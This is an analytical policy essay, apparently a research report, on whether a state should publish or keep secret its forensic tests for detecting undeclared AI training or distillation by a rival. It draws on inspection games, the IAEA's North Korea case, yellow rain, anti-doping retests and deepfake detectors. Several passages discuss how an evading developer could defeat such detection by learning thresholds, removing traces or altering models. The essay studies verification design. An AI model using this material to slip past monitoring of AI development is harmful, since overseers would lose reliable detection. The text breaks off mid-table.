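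The bank is certain to make fewer mistakes by publishing its rule if hiding it would change the outcome for a share of applicants more than twice the error rate under a public rule. Suppose the bank gets 5% of cases wrong with a public rule. Secrecy can correct at most those 5%. If it changes the outcome for 12% of applicants, it must create new errors for at least 7%, so the bank makes more mistakes overall.

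Ghalme and colleagues also simulated how applicants would respond, using 20,222 real loan requests from the lending site Prosper. When applicants had seen few past decisions, secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points, and roughly half of the creditworthy applicants whom a public rule would have approved failed to get a loan. Secrecy still raised the error rate by about 4 points when each applicant had seen 4,096 decisions. In one simulation with artificial data, however, secrecy made the bank more accurate. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) credits Ghalme and colleagues with being the first to show that secrecy can raise the error rate.

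This does not show that A would catch more violations by publishing. In their theory, hiding the rule changes the bank's decision only for some applicants, and always from approval to rejection. If approval corresponds to clearing a model and rejection to accusing its developer, secrecy leads to more accusations, some against guilty states and some against innocent ones. The price of opacity is positive if the innocent ones outnumber the guilty. The result therefore supports the assumption that secrecy helps detection, but it also suggests that secrecy may lead to many false accusations.

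An innocent developer fits this theory reasonably well. If it knew the test, it could avoid harmless design choices that resemble a violation, or keep records to explain them. The rest of the theory fits B less well. A bank has thousands of borrowers whose later payments show whether it was right to lend, while A has few suspects and may never learn the truth about some of them. The bank also doesn't have to convince anyone before it refuses a loan, so acceptance is always 1.

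### Security games and inspection games

In security games, a defender divides a limited number of guards among several targets, and an attacker chooses where to strike. In *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*, Guo, An and colleagues (2017) let the defender hide some guards, as police do with plainclothes officers. The attacker knows the probability of each possible number of guards but sees only those the defender reveals.

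In their example, a police station has either one or two patrols, with equal probability, to protect two valuable districts and a minor one. An attacker gains 12 from an unguarded valuable district and 2 from the minor one if it is unguarded, and the police lose the same amount. If a station with two patrols reveals both, it loses 1.5 on average. If it always hides one, the attacker cannot tell which kind of station it faces and attacks a valuable district. The two patrols are guarding both valuable districts, so the station loses nothing.

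Openness becomes better when the police have something to gain that the attacker does not lose. If the police receive a reward of 8 for guarding the minor district when the attacker strikes there, the attacker now goes to that district. With openness, the station with two patrols gains 0.5 on average, while secrecy still gives it 0.

Guo and colleagues prove that secrecy is at least as good as openness if the game is zero-sum, meaning that one side gains what the other loses. Otherwise, openness can be better, and their experiments suggest that even a modest departure from zero-sum can be enough. A and B are not in a zero-sum game if both prefer a working agreement to an unrestricted race. This favors openness, but the theory gives only limited help with forensics because it leaves out whether others believe a detection, which doesn't affect whether a patrol stops an attacker.

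Inspection games, in which an inspector checks whether an inspectee has obeyed an agreement, are closer to the case of A and B. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) allow the inspectee to manipulate data to hide a violation, as B might alter a model or misreport its training. They also study "leadership", in which the inspector announces and commits to a strategy in advance.

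Suppose an inspectee will obey the agreement if the chance of an inspection is above 20%. Without a commitment, the inspector may be tempted to save money by not inspecting an inspectee it expects to comply. The inspectee can foresee this, which gives it a reason to cheat. If the inspector commits to inspecting slightly more than 20% of sites, the inspectee is better off complying. The inspector can still keep secret which sites it will visit, just as the questions in a keyed test are kept secret.

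In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) apply the same idea to inspections that can produce false alarms. They assume the inspector tells the inspectee its procedures in advance, and conclude that under reasonable assumptions the inspectee will obey the rules.

This gives A a reason to announce how it will examine every released model. But a promise to test every model will deter B only if the test still works once B knows how it works. The theory also usually leaves out disputes about the inspector's honesty, which A can't avoid.

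### The price of acceptance

A also has choices between full secrecy and full publication. It could disclose the method in stages or place it in escrow with a third party. To compare such an arrangement with secrecy, A can calculate how much acceptance it buys per unit of detection lost:

rate = (a(new) − a(secret)) / (d(secret) − d(new))

In the original example, full publication raises acceptance by 0.5 and lowers detection by 0.3, so the rate of acceptance gained to detection lost is about 1.7. An arrangement is better than secrecy only if its rate exceeds a(new) / d(secret), which for full publication is 0.8 / 0.8, or 1. Suppose escrow would raise acceptance only to 0.6 but leave detection at 0.75. Its rate would be 0.3 / 0.05, or 6, and the chance of consequences would be 0.45, compared with 0.40 under full publication.

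A high rate is not enough if the gain in acceptance is tiny. An arrangement that raised acceptance from 0.30 to 0.32 and lowered detection from 0.800 to 0.799 would have a rate of 20, but the chance of consequences would only rise from 0.24 to about 0.26. If an arrangement doesn't lower detection, A can't calculate a rate, and any gain in acceptance is worth having unless the arrangement makes false accusations too persuasive or costs too much to set up.

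## Keeping sources and methods secret

The comparison so far has involved one suspect. An intelligence service usually watches many, and publishing a method to win an argument about one of them may stop it from working on all the others. In the earlier example, publishing the method after B's first release left A worse off if three or more further violations followed. If A uses the same method on five other states, their violations count towards that total too, because they can also read the publication.

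Some sources are lost the first time a government uses them publicly. If it publishes the transcript of an intercepted call, the callers will change phones, and if it publishes something that only a few people knew, an informant may go to prison or die. *Secrets in Global Governance*, a 2020 book by Carnegie and Carson on international organisations, gives an example from the wars in the former Yugoslavia. Germany released drone photographs, which alerted Serbian leaders and let them return to the mass graves, destroy them and scatter the evidence.

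Publication can still be worthwhile when it exposes sources and methods. In October 1962, the United States released photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, which damaged Soviet credibility and won President Kennedy a great deal of support at home. In a draft chapter of the book, Carnegie and Carson quote a complaint in a CIA memo from March 1963 that "the Soviets will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". The agency's director also circulated an assessment that the disclosures had impaired American intelligence collection. The CIA may have exaggerated the damage, since it depends on secrecy and has reason to rate any loss of it as serious.

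### The disclosure dilemma

The political scientists Carnegie and Carson call this kind of choice a disclosure dilemma. If a state reveals private information that another state broke the rules, there is an "incrimination benefit", such as sanctions against a rival, but there is also an "adaptation cost", the harm done when others change their behaviour because of what they learn. For A, the benefit comes from greater acceptance of its finding, and the adaptation cost is mainly a lost ability to detect undeclared training.

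A state faces a dilemma only if it would gain by revealing a violation and lose by revealing how it detected it. It usually has nothing to gain by revealing a friend's violation. It loses little by revealing a method if its targets can't easily change their behaviour, already know about the method, or will soon learn of it from a leak. A forensic test that universities have published is one such method, because the targets can already read about it.

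A state can protect its sources and methods by publishing its conclusion without the sensitive details, a practice intelligence officers call scrubbing. Carnegie and Carson see two problems with it. Courts and inspectors often need the details in order to act, and without them, other states cannot correct for the accuser's known bias. The American advisory of September 2026 on distillation was largely a scrubbed disclosure, and it had the second problem.

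A state could also show everything only to its closest allies, but those are rarely the states it has to convince. Carnegie and Carson point out that in a nuclear dispute, the United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence but need the votes of Ghana and Estonia. States in this position mostly stay silent. In 1978, American officials had clear signs that Pakistan had misled them about a secret nuclear weapons programme. They withheld the evidence, even though they recognised that publicity would help other states put pressure on Pakistan.

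Carnegie and Carson propose giving the evidence to an international organisation that can keep a secret. Its experts would restrict access to the material, check it against other sources, and publish their conclusions without the sensitive parts. The organisation needs good security and a reputation for neutral, technical judgement, because other states must trust its conclusions about material they will never see. Its security does not have to be perfect. One official told them that member states expected a few countries known for cyber espionage to have access to some of his organisation's systems, but kept using those systems because they still kept almost everyone else out.

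That example is less reassuring for AI forensics than for most subjects, because a state capable of secretly training a frontier model would probably be among the few that could break in. A also wants to hide the method from that state more than from any other.

Rules that protect confidential information can lead governments to share evidence, as they did at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The United States had helped set up the tribunal but was reluctant to give it classified material. After the tribunal adopted such rules, American officials supplied intelligence that helped prosecutors indict senior leaders, including Slobodan Milošević, then the president of Yugoslavia.

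A state that wants to prove its innocence can face the same dilemma. In a dispute with the European Union over shipbuilding subsidies, South Korea refused to reveal its shipbuilders' costs because, it said, competitors would benefit. The EU could not tell whether this was the real reason or whether the figures would have proved its complaint. If B were innocent but refused to open its training records, A would face the same uncertainty, so a body able to keep secrets might obtain evidence from both.

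### The test on the nuclear agency

The best evidence that protecting secrets leads to more disclosure comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities. The agency had little ability to handle intelligence from member states in the decades after its founding, but strengthened its protections after the Cold War. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) collected new data on intelligence that states disclosed to the agency and analysed every known case of a state seeking nuclear weapons. They found that after the agency became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

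The rise in sharing is what the theory predicts, but other things changed at the same time. Carnegie and Carson argue that the end of the Cold War made the agency's reforms politically possible. It could also have made states more willing to share intelligence even without those reforms, and it removed some of the pressure on states to build weapons. Any researcher's data would also be missing disclosures that stayed confidential.

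The fall in suspected facilities is harder to interpret. Better intelligence may deter states from building secret plants, which would leave fewer to suspect, but in the short run an agency that receives more tips might suspect more sites. The fall suggests that deterrence outweighed this effect or that something else reduced the number of plants. The study makes it plausible that a confidentiality system would help to enforce an AI agreement, but the size of the effect on nuclear programmes is probably a poor guide to the effect on AI training.

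Carnegie and Carson identify two drawbacks of the arrangement. It conflicts with the principle that international organisations should be open, since states may face sanctions partly because of evidence that most members have not seen. It also gives influence to the states that supply information, because they can decide who comes under scrutiny by choosing what to share. If France gives a tribunal intelligence about one Serbian leader, nobody outside France knows whether it has withheld intelligence about another.

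Applied to AI training, this could produce a very uneven record of enforcement. A might report every suspicious model from B and none from its own allies. Even if every report were accurate, the published findings would show only B's violations. The agency could reduce this bias by testing everyone's released models itself, but it would need methods it can use without A's permission.

States also have reasons for silence unrelated to protecting sources. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson, 2018) examines why a state that wants the rules to survive may hide another's violation. Publicity can persuade other governments that cheating is common and carries little stigma, or that a neighbour's violation threatens them and they must respond in kind. Carnegie and Carson find that American leaders tended to conceal nuclear violations when they thought the programme was irreversible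 and would lead others to follow. When a state says it can't reveal its evidence of a violation without exposing a source, it may be telling the truth, or it may not want a third state to learn how far ahead the violator is.

### Leads and proof

The tribunal's new rules also let prosecutors use intelligence as "lead evidence" to decide where to investigate, without having to produce it in court. A state can protect a secret forensic method in the same way. It uses the method to decide whom to suspect, then relies on an inspection or an open test for the evidence that other states judge.

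Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, argues that national intelligence agencies are more flexible than international inspectors and better at finding the first signs of a secret programme. Inspectors have a legitimacy that intelligence agencies lack, so states let them in, and they can confirm or disprove an allegation on site. He considers intelligence sharing essential to verifying arms control agreements, though it creates risks for both sides.

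For an intelligence agency that gives inspectors a tip, the most obvious risk is a leak. The inspectors risk appearing to serve whoever supplied the tip. In November 2012, officials from a country critical of Iran's nuclear programme leaked a document about it to the Associated Press. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2012) reported speculation in Vienna that Israeli or Western officials had leaked it to prevent a negotiated settlement. Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, refused to say whether his agency knew of the document. Even a refusal to comment leaves people guessing which governments are giving the inspectors information, and why.

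Leads are most valuable when proof is hard to obtain. Take the 1,000 situations from the earlier example, with 200 violations, and suppose a secret method flags 180 of the guilty and 40 of the innocent. Inspectors who can make only 20 visits will reach about 4 violators if they choose at random, but about 16 if they choose among the 220 flagged cases. Other states don't have to trust the secret method, because any sanctions would be based on what the inspectors found. A false lead mostly just wastes a visit, though it also exposes an innocent developer's laboratory to outsiders.

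The lead adds less if the proof is an open forensic test, because anyone can run that test on every released model without first using a secret method to choose among them. Suppose the open test detects 60% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of innocent models. On all 1,000 models, it would produce 120 true findings and 8 false ones. If A pursued only the models that its secret method had also flagged, the false findings would fall to 0.4 and the true ones to 108, provided that the two methods' errors are unrelated.

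A can also use intelligence to choose which comparison to make. Open tests of whether one model was derived from another need a candidate parent, and an informant might name one that A would not otherwise have tried. If the parent model is public, anyone can then repeat the comparison without learning about the informant.

### North Korea in 1993

The IAEA's dispute with North Korea is the clearest example of a lead from secret sources. In May 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium in 1990, in a single operation at its Yongbyon nuclear centre. IAEA inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste from the process, and by July the results had begun to conflict with the declaration.

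The composition of the waste implied that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared, and the plutonium implied waste that the inspectors had not seen. The samples also indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times instead of once. In a briefing to the UN Security Council published by the IAEA (1993), Hans Blix, the agency's director general, compared the declared plutonium and waste to two gloves that don't match. The inspectors could not tell from the analysis whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

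North Korea had allowed the sampling voluntarily. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from the American national laboratory PNNL, former IAEA staff recall that the agency's work in Iraq had rapidly improved its technical abilities, and that the North Koreans didn't know how much a sample could reveal. Their ignorance helped the agency once, as a secret forensic test might help A with B's first model.

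The samples showed that something was missing, but it took American intelligence to locate it. In September 1992, two IAEA officials visited two sites that the agency suspected of holding waste. The visit was enough to satisfy them that one was not nuclear. The other was a building that their hosts described as having one storey. Satellite pictures taken during its construction showed a lower storey, since hidden by landscaping, with a layout that strongly suggested waste disposal. Other pictures showed workers covering a third location with earth, removing the road to it and planting trees. The layout of this third location resembled that of a waste site the agency already knew about near Baghdad.

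Waste was a good thing to look for. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, according to Blix's briefing. Similarly, an AI model's weights fit on a few disks, but the data centre used to train it is hard to hide.

North Korea refused to let inspectors take samples at the building or the buried site, calling both military. It also objected that the agency had relied on information from a third party. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the agency replied that its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore other information. The samples put the agency in a much stronger position than the satellite pictures alone would have. A state could have dismissed the pictures as American propaganda, but the samples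 came from material North Korea itself had handed over.

In late February 1993, the agency's governing board met in closed session and saw the pictures and a detailed account of the samples. It then agreed without a vote to call on North Korea to admit the inspectors. PNNL's interviewees say this was the first time the board had received such a presentation. On 12 March, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accused agency officials of joining a hostile party's plot. On 1 April, the board found North Korea in breach of its agreement with the agency.

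The board found North Korea in breach mainly because it refused access. Inspectors had not proved how much plutonium was missing, and 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023) notes that North Korea provided no access to either site. Inspectors never got the proof that the lead pointed to, but the lead still had consequences because the agreement allowed special inspections when a state's information was inadequate, and every member could see that the refusal was a violation. Under an AI agreement with no such right of access, the accuser would have had only a suspicion and some images.

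The pictures themselves would be much less sensitive today. In 1992, intelligence agencies held such imagery. 38 North, which publishes analysis of North Korea, has since published satellite images tracking activity at the same waste site.

### Violations that only the secret method can see

The division between lead and proof fails if inspectors have no other evidence to find. Suppose B trained its model in rented data centres, deleted the records and sent the engineers home, and the only remaining trace is a pattern in the weights that only A's test detects. Inspectors would find nothing, and B would pass every open test. A would be worse off, because other states would count the clean inspection as evidence against A's method. A could then keep quiet, publish the method and lose its future use, or look for a trusted body to run the test under escrow.

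Investigators may rarely have to rely on a secret test to detect very large training runs, which leave traces in chip purchases, electricity use and the memories of many employees. They are more likely to need one for distillation, in which a student model is trained on a teacher model's outputs. A student can pick up a detectable trace from a few dozen examples, and training on them would hardly show in a data centre's power use. The evidence would be in the student model itself and in the teacher's account logs, so if the only test of the weights that works is secret, inspections may not be able to replace it.

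Delay can turn an ordinary violation into one of this kind. North Korea was burying its suspected waste site while it negotiated with the agency, and a state could erase training logs in an afternoon. A therefore benefits from preparing the open part of its case before it reveals a suspicion. B can't recall an open-weight model that others have downloaded, but A should expect all other evidence to start disappearing when it asks its first question.

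Inspectors can also reveal a secret source by acting on its information. If they ignore hundreds of data centres and drive straight to the right one, B will look for an informant. They could hide that visit among routine ones, but they would have to make more visits.

### Yellow rain

In the "yellow rain" affair of the 1980s, the US government announced a laboratory finding before anyone else had confirmed it. On 13 September 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig said in West Berlin that the United States had physical evidence of toxin warfare in Southeast Asia. The administration blamed Soviet-backed forces in Laos and Cambodia. Refugees had described a yellow substance falling from aircraft, and a laboratory at the University of Minnesota had reported finding trichothecenes, poisons made by fungi.

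At the time of the speech, the only physical evidence was one analysis of a leaf and stem from Cambodia. *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) uses declassified documents to trace how the result reached Haig. The intelligence analyst who had reported it, and others in her office, thought releasing it without corroborating tests was "ill-advised". They went along with the release after hearing that the news would come out anyway. A State Department official advised keeping the finding from the press for a few days longer, for "the maximum impact".

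Other laboratories then tried to find the toxins. Meselson and Robinson (2008), in *The Yellow Rain Affair*, give their results.

| Laboratory | Samples from alleged attacks | Share with trichothecenes |
|---|---|---|
| University of Minnesota | About 80 blood and urine samples | Nearly 40% |
| US Army, Maryland | 251 environmental samples | None |
| Porton Down, Britain | About 50 environmental and 20 biomedical | None |
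| Swedish defence research institute | About 50 samples | None |

The laboratories disagreed most sharply over a yellow powder from Laos known as C-168-81. The Minnesota laboratory reported 143 parts per million of one toxin, the highest level it found in any sample. The American and British military laboratories found nothing in their portions of the powder, though they could have detected a few parts per million. Defenders of the accusation said the toxins had decomposed in the meantime, but the toxins are stable in pure form, and Meselson and Robinson know of no experiment showing that they would break down in storage.

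One other laboratory, at Rutgers University, did find a positive result. *Presence of four Fusarium mycotoxins and synthetic material in 'yellow rain'* (1982) reports at least 48 parts per million of the same toxin in a single sample, along with signs of an artificial ingredient. Later examination showed this sample was also mostly pollen.

A scientist at Porton Down first noticed pollen in the yellow material in January 1982, using an ordinary microscope. Laboratories in several countries eventually examined at least 100 samples, and all consisted mainly of pollen. American officials suggested that the Soviets had added it to help the poison lodge in the lungs. A Yale zoologist proposed instead that the spots were the droppings of wild honeybees. In March 1984, he, Matthew Meselson and a Thai bee expert watched bees in Thailand release a shower of yellow spots over an acre or more. Chinese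 scientists had traced a similar scare to bees in 1976 and published the result the next year, but Western investigators did not learn of it until 1983.

The Minnesota results may have come from contaminated samples, since the laboratory had worked for years with much larger amounts of the same toxins. The US government had said that the toxins appeared only in samples from alleged attacks. But an American military intelligence report of April 1987 listed positive results for 24 of 146 control subjects, or about 16%, and concluded that the blood and urine samples could not serve as evidence. If the government had measured the rate of positive results among controls and published it in 1981, the accusation would have looked much weaker from the start.

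Meselson helped refute the accusation, so he and his co-authors are not neutral historians. But the strongest evidence against it comes from government laboratories in the United States and allied countries, which had no wish to embarrass the US government.

Protecting sources explains only part of the secrecy in the yellow rain case. Officials claimed to have secret intelligence confirming the dates of attacks that refugees had reported. A joint team from the Defense and State Departments later found that three families from neighbouring houses could not agree to within four months on when an alleged attack took place. Intelligence that matched such dates exactly should have aroused suspicion, but nobody outside the government could examine it. In November 1985, the team reported that the information about yellow rain in Laos was too incomplete or implausible to support conclusions. The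 government never acknowledged this publicly and, according to Robinson and colleagues, was still repeating the charge in 1987.

Outsiders could challenge the finding because refugees had given samples of the yellow spots to officials from several countries, and any good chemist could test them. Other states could likewise challenge a finding about an open-weight model, although they would have to use their own tests if A kept its method secret.

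### The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya

In 1997, the United States mistakenly accused Russia of conducting a nuclear test. Scientists working openly corrected the mistake within days, but the US government took months. On 16 August, instruments had recorded a small seismic event near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic island group where Russia had its nuclear test site. Russia had promised not to test. According to RFE/RL, CIA analysts told senior officials that the event was a nuclear explosion. The United States questioned Russia, which denied the charge and demanded an apology.

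Seismologists outside the government located the event under the Kara Sea, about 100 kilometres from the test site. Richards and Kim (1997), writing in *Nature*, say this took only days and that an event there could only have been an earthquake. At the end of August, American spokesmen were still saying it had "explosive characteristics".

The location does not depend on trusting any one government. An earthquake or explosion sends out fast P waves and slower S waves, and the gap between their arrivals grows with distance from the source. If the waves travel at speeds v(P) and v(S), then

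distance = gap × v(P) × v(S) / (v(P) − v(S))

At typical speeds of 8 and 4.6 kilometres per second, each second of the gap represents about 11 kilometres. An event 80 kilometres farther from a recording station than the test site would lengthen the gap by about seven seconds, which is easy to see. Seismologists could also compare the new recording with those of earlier nuclear tests at the site.

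By November, experts in the United States, Britain, Norway and Canada strongly agreed that the event was a small earthquake, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The CIA, however, said on 4 November, after consulting a panel of outside experts, that the event was "almost certainly" not nuclear but that the seismic data could not show whether it was an earthquake or an explosion. Arms Control Today's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997) notes that the government took more than two months to rule out a nuclear test, even though the location strongly favoured an earthquake.

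The secret evidence had some value. The panel agreed with the CIA that Russia had carried out experiments related to nuclear weapons at the test site in mid-August. American analysts apparently knew about real activity at the site, saw a seismic event nearby at the same time, and connected the two. The connection was wrong, and scientists in other countries could check the seismic part of it.

A could make the same mistake with AI. Its satellites might correctly show that one of B's data centres was unusually busy in March, and a forensic test might find an odd pattern in a model that B released in April. The activity could be an ordinary training run below the treaty's limit, and the pattern could come from an unusual but harmless design. But analysts who had seen the satellite pictures might take the two together as proof of undeclared training. If A published its forensic work, other scientists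 might find the harmless explanation before A imposed sanctions, without A revealing anything about its satellites.

A government that has made such an accusation may be slow to withdraw it. In October 1997, the Washington Post report *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* said the administration had still not publicly cleared Russia. Some officials and independent scientists attributed this partly to lingering distrust of Russian activity near the site, and partly to the CIA and senior policymakers being reluctant to admit a mistake.

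## Disclosure in stages

Staged disclosure means releasing a forensic method in parts, to successive audiences, or after a delay. For example, a state could keep a method secret during one dispute and publish it later, or show it only to some states. A would aim to convince the states that doubt its finding while B learns as little as possible and as late as possible.

### Time, audience and part

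If A delays publishing its detection method, it protects its ability to examine the models B releases in the meantime, because B has to build them without knowing the test. This protection ends when A publishes, but until then it doesn't depend on anyone outside A.

A can instead share the method only with scientists from, say, ten undecided states, who can start checking the finding immediately. The method then stays secret only as long as none of them leaks it. If each state independently has a 5% chance of leaking it to B within a year, the chance that B gets it in that time is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 30 states, it is about 79%.

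A can also withhold parts of the method from everyone. For instance, if A withholds the code and the names of the reference models, B can't easily test ways to evade detection in advance, but doubters can't reproduce the score.

A can combine these approaches. It could describe the principle on the day it accuses B, give the code to a few foreign laboratories a month later, and publish everything after a year.

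### Archived releases

A delay is most attractive when B's model is open-weight, because publishing the method can then only help B with later models.

In the earlier comparison of secrecy with publication, A's detection rate fell from 80% to 50% once B could read the method. If A publishes, a model that B released before publication has a 64% chance of leading to consequences, and one released afterwards has a 40% chance. If A never publishes, the chance is 24% for every model.

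The later A publishes, the more models face the higher chance of detection. But A has to wait longer for the consequences of a finding, and they may be worth less by then. Suppose B releases one model from undeclared training each year for six years. The table adds up the chances of detection for all six models, reducing the value of a finding for each year that other states have to wait for the method. It ignores the possibility that some of those states act before the method is published.

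| When A publishes | Each year of waiting costs 10% | Each year of waiting costs 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first release | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| After the first release | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| After the third release | 2.93 | 2.45 |
| After the fifth release | 3.02 | 1.88 |
| Never | 1.44 | 1.44 |

A should publish after the fifth release if findings lose little value over time, and after the first if they lose much of it. Waiting for the second release is worthwhile only if a finding keeps more than 62.5% of its value over the year, which is also the share of detection that remains after publication (0.5 / 0.8).

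The argument fails if B offers the model only as an online service, because B could alter or withdraw it before anyone else repeated the test. A could save the model's answers, but it could not put new questions to the original version, and other states would have to trust A's records. A would need to invite foreign scientists to test the service before publishing anything.

It also fails if B guessed the method early, which could easily happen if the secret test builds on published research. If B altered the model before release, the archived copy doesn't carry the trace, and detection is below 80% no matter when A publishes. A's best hope would then be to run a different test on the archived copy.

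Other states also need to know that the archived file is the one B released. If the model is popular, they can compare many copies. But if B withdrew a model after only a few downloads, B could claim that A had tampered with its copy. Several states could guard against this by downloading each new model and recording its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents.

### Stored samples in sport

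Anti-doping authorities already work this way. They keep athletes' urine and blood for years and test it again when they have better methods.

In 2003, American authorities developed a steroid test without the knowledge of the athletes who had given the samples. According to a timeline by the US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA), an anonymous caller told the agency on 5 June that athletes were using an undetectable steroid, and a syringe containing some of it arrived the next day. By the time of the national track and field championships two weeks later, the Olympic-accredited laboratory at UCLA had found a steroid in the syringe but had not yet identified it.

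The steroid tended to break apart in the heat of the laboratory's standard equipment. The Los Angeles Times' *Breaking the Code* describes how the chemists sketched possible molecules, made the most likely one, and found that it gave the same readings as the sample. They named it tetrahydrogestrinone, or THG, and found an additive that kept it stable during testing.

USADA had an outside chemist verify the structure. The laboratory then tested about 350 stored samples from the championships and 200 others, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Intentional Doping of the Worst Sort’ Found Among U.S. Track Athletes*. On 23 September, the laboratory reported that five athletes had tested positive. USADA announced the discovery in October, and late that month all accredited laboratories received the method and a reference sample of THG. Swimming's international federation decided to retest all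 312 samples from its recent world championships, according to Swimming World's *FINA To Test for Designer Steroid THG*. The UCLA chemists published their technique in a scientific journal the following year.

The method went from one laboratory to a few outside experts, then to every accredited laboratory, and finally to the public. The outside experts checked it before the accusations, and it stayed secret long enough to catch athletes who thought they were safe.

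USADA also had less to lose from publication than A would. An athlete who learned of the THG test had to stop using THG to avoid detection, whereas B might be able to remove the trace of undeclared training and keep the capable model.

The Olympic retests were much larger. The International Olympic Committee, or IOC (2017), selected 1,053 of about 4,800 samples from the 2008 Beijing Games for retesting, which led to 65 cases. For the 2012 London Games, the International Testing Agency's *Re-Analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022) reports 2,727 retested samples and 73 violations, and athletes lost 31 medals as a result. These are violation rates of about 6% and 3%, but they don't estimate how common doping was, because the authorities had picked athletes they considered at risk of doping.

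Most of the London cases came from a new test for long-term metabolites, substances the body makes from a steroid that stay detectable for longer. The test did not exist in 2012, so athletes could not plan around it. The retests also led to the suspension of 41 athletes who were eligible for the 2016 Games in Rio, according to the IOC.

Retesting uses up a stored urine sample but not a stored file. To save urine, the IOC preferred to wait until it had new tests worth running. The International Testing Agency (2022) likewise planned to delay the Rio retests to take advantage of newer methods. They could not wait indefinitely, because the time limit for bringing a case was eight years for London and is now ten. A can run each new test on B's model as soon as the test is ready, though an agreement might also set a time limit.

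Retesting might also deter violations. A could announce that it keeps every model B releases and will test it again with methods that do not exist yet. B would then have to consider those future methods when estimating its chance of being caught, even though A had not described them. The experience in sport is only partly encouraging. In 2009 the IOC punished five athletes, including a gold medallist, after retesting samples from the Beijing Games, but dozens of athletes still doped for the 2012 London Games.

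### What an accused athlete can learn

Accredited anti-doping laboratories share their methods, but the IOC does not reveal its exact plan for whom to test and when, because "the more unpredictable testing is, the more effective the deterrence". An athlete who is accused because of a test can then find out a good deal about that test.

The Estonian skier Andrus Veerpalu tested positive for growth hormone in January 2011. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2011/A/2566 Andrus Veerpalu v. International Ski Federation* sets out the procedure that followed. He had a second blood sample analysed while his own expert watched. He received the laboratory's documentation of both analyses and sent it technical questions. The laboratory replied and corrected a mistake in the documents. Veerpalu's lawyers still complained that the ski federation had not handed over everything needed to validate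 the method.

The federation's own panel banned Veerpalu for three years, saying it was in no position to review a method that the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) had approved. On appeal, the Court of Arbitration for Sport did review the method. According to its *CAS Declares the Testing Method for the Detection of Human Growth Hormone* (2013), the judges found the test itself reliable but found flaws in the statistics behind its decision limits, the thresholds for calling a result positive. These limits are essential for avoiding false positives. The judges overturned the ban, although they thought many factors suggested that Veerpalu had taken the hormone.

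A would be tempted to withhold this part of its method, since thresholds are so useful to evaders. But a tribunal with the same standards would probably reject A's finding if A refused to show how it had set the threshold. The rejection might also do damage in later cases. In a later growth hormone case described by the Court of Arbitration for Sport, the decision under appeal relied largely on the Veerpalu ruling.

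Current rules make such challenges harder. Under *Article 3* of the New Zealand Sport Integrity Commission's rules, a hearing panel presumes that a method is valid if it has passed peer review or if WADA approved it after consulting scientists. An athlete who wants to dispute this must first notify WADA, which can then join the case. The athlete can still challenge the method, but independent scientists have normally seen it beforehand. A could not claim the same presumption for a test that only its own intelligence service had examined.

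WADA also tries out tests without accusing anyone. Under its *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026), laboratories look for certain substances that are not banned and report how often they find them. WADA publishes the list of substances but keeps the athletes anonymous, and a positive result is not a violation. When WADA adds a substance to the list, laboratories may check old samples and data for it. States could similarly run a new forensic test on every archived model and publish only the share it flagged. If it flagged a third of them, few states would believe that every flag meant a violation, and A would know to fix the test before using it against B.

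### Software flaws

Computer security researchers also disclose in stages, a practice known as coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw first tells the company that makes the software, and later tells the public. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally publishes after 45 days, whether or not the company has fixed the flaw. Google's Project Zero team allows 90 days, and if the company fixes the flaw in time, the team generally waits another 30 days so that users can install the update.

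The deadline stops a company from repeatedly asking for more time. In forensics the accuser, A, is the one with a reason to stall, so the deadline would have to apply to A. An agreement could require any state that makes a public accusation to publish its method within a fixed period. A could also copy a practice that Project Zero began testing in 2025. Within a week of reporting a flaw, the team announces which product is affected and when the deadline expires, but gives no technical details.

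The order in which people learn of a software flaw carries over less well to flaws in detection methods. A software company hears first because it can repair the flaw. If a monitored state heard first, it would get a head start on evasion. Early notice is more useful to the states that look for violations, since they can start preparing other tests.

A forensic method that evaders have learned to defeat can't be patched the way software can. Users who install a software update are safe from the old flaw even if every attacker understands it. A, the party running the tests, has to find a new method, which could take months or years, so it may be more sensible to publish the old one when its replacement works than after a fixed number of days. If the replacement also detects 80% of violations, the next model from B, the party being tested, again faces a test B could not prepare for. The two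 tests must rely on different traces, or B could defeat both with one alteration.

A secret can also come out early when many people are preparing for its disclosure. Intel and other companies planned to announce Meltdown and Spectre, two families of flaws in computer processors, on 9 January 2018. Outsiders noticed unexplained changes to the Linux operating system and began to guess the reason, so the companies announced the flaws six days early. B might similarly guess at A's method if A's researchers suddenly started collecting old versions of B's models.

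### Deepfake detectors

Programs that recognise deepfakes (AI-generated pictures, video and sound) lose their value in much the same way as forensic tests. For *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) consulted ten specialists from the media, technology companies and human rights work, and distinguished five levels of access to a detector. The last column of the table applies these levels to A's test.

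| Access to the detector | What an evader can do | Equivalent for A |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the finished detector | Test fakes privately and train a generator to beat it | Publishing the code and thresholds |
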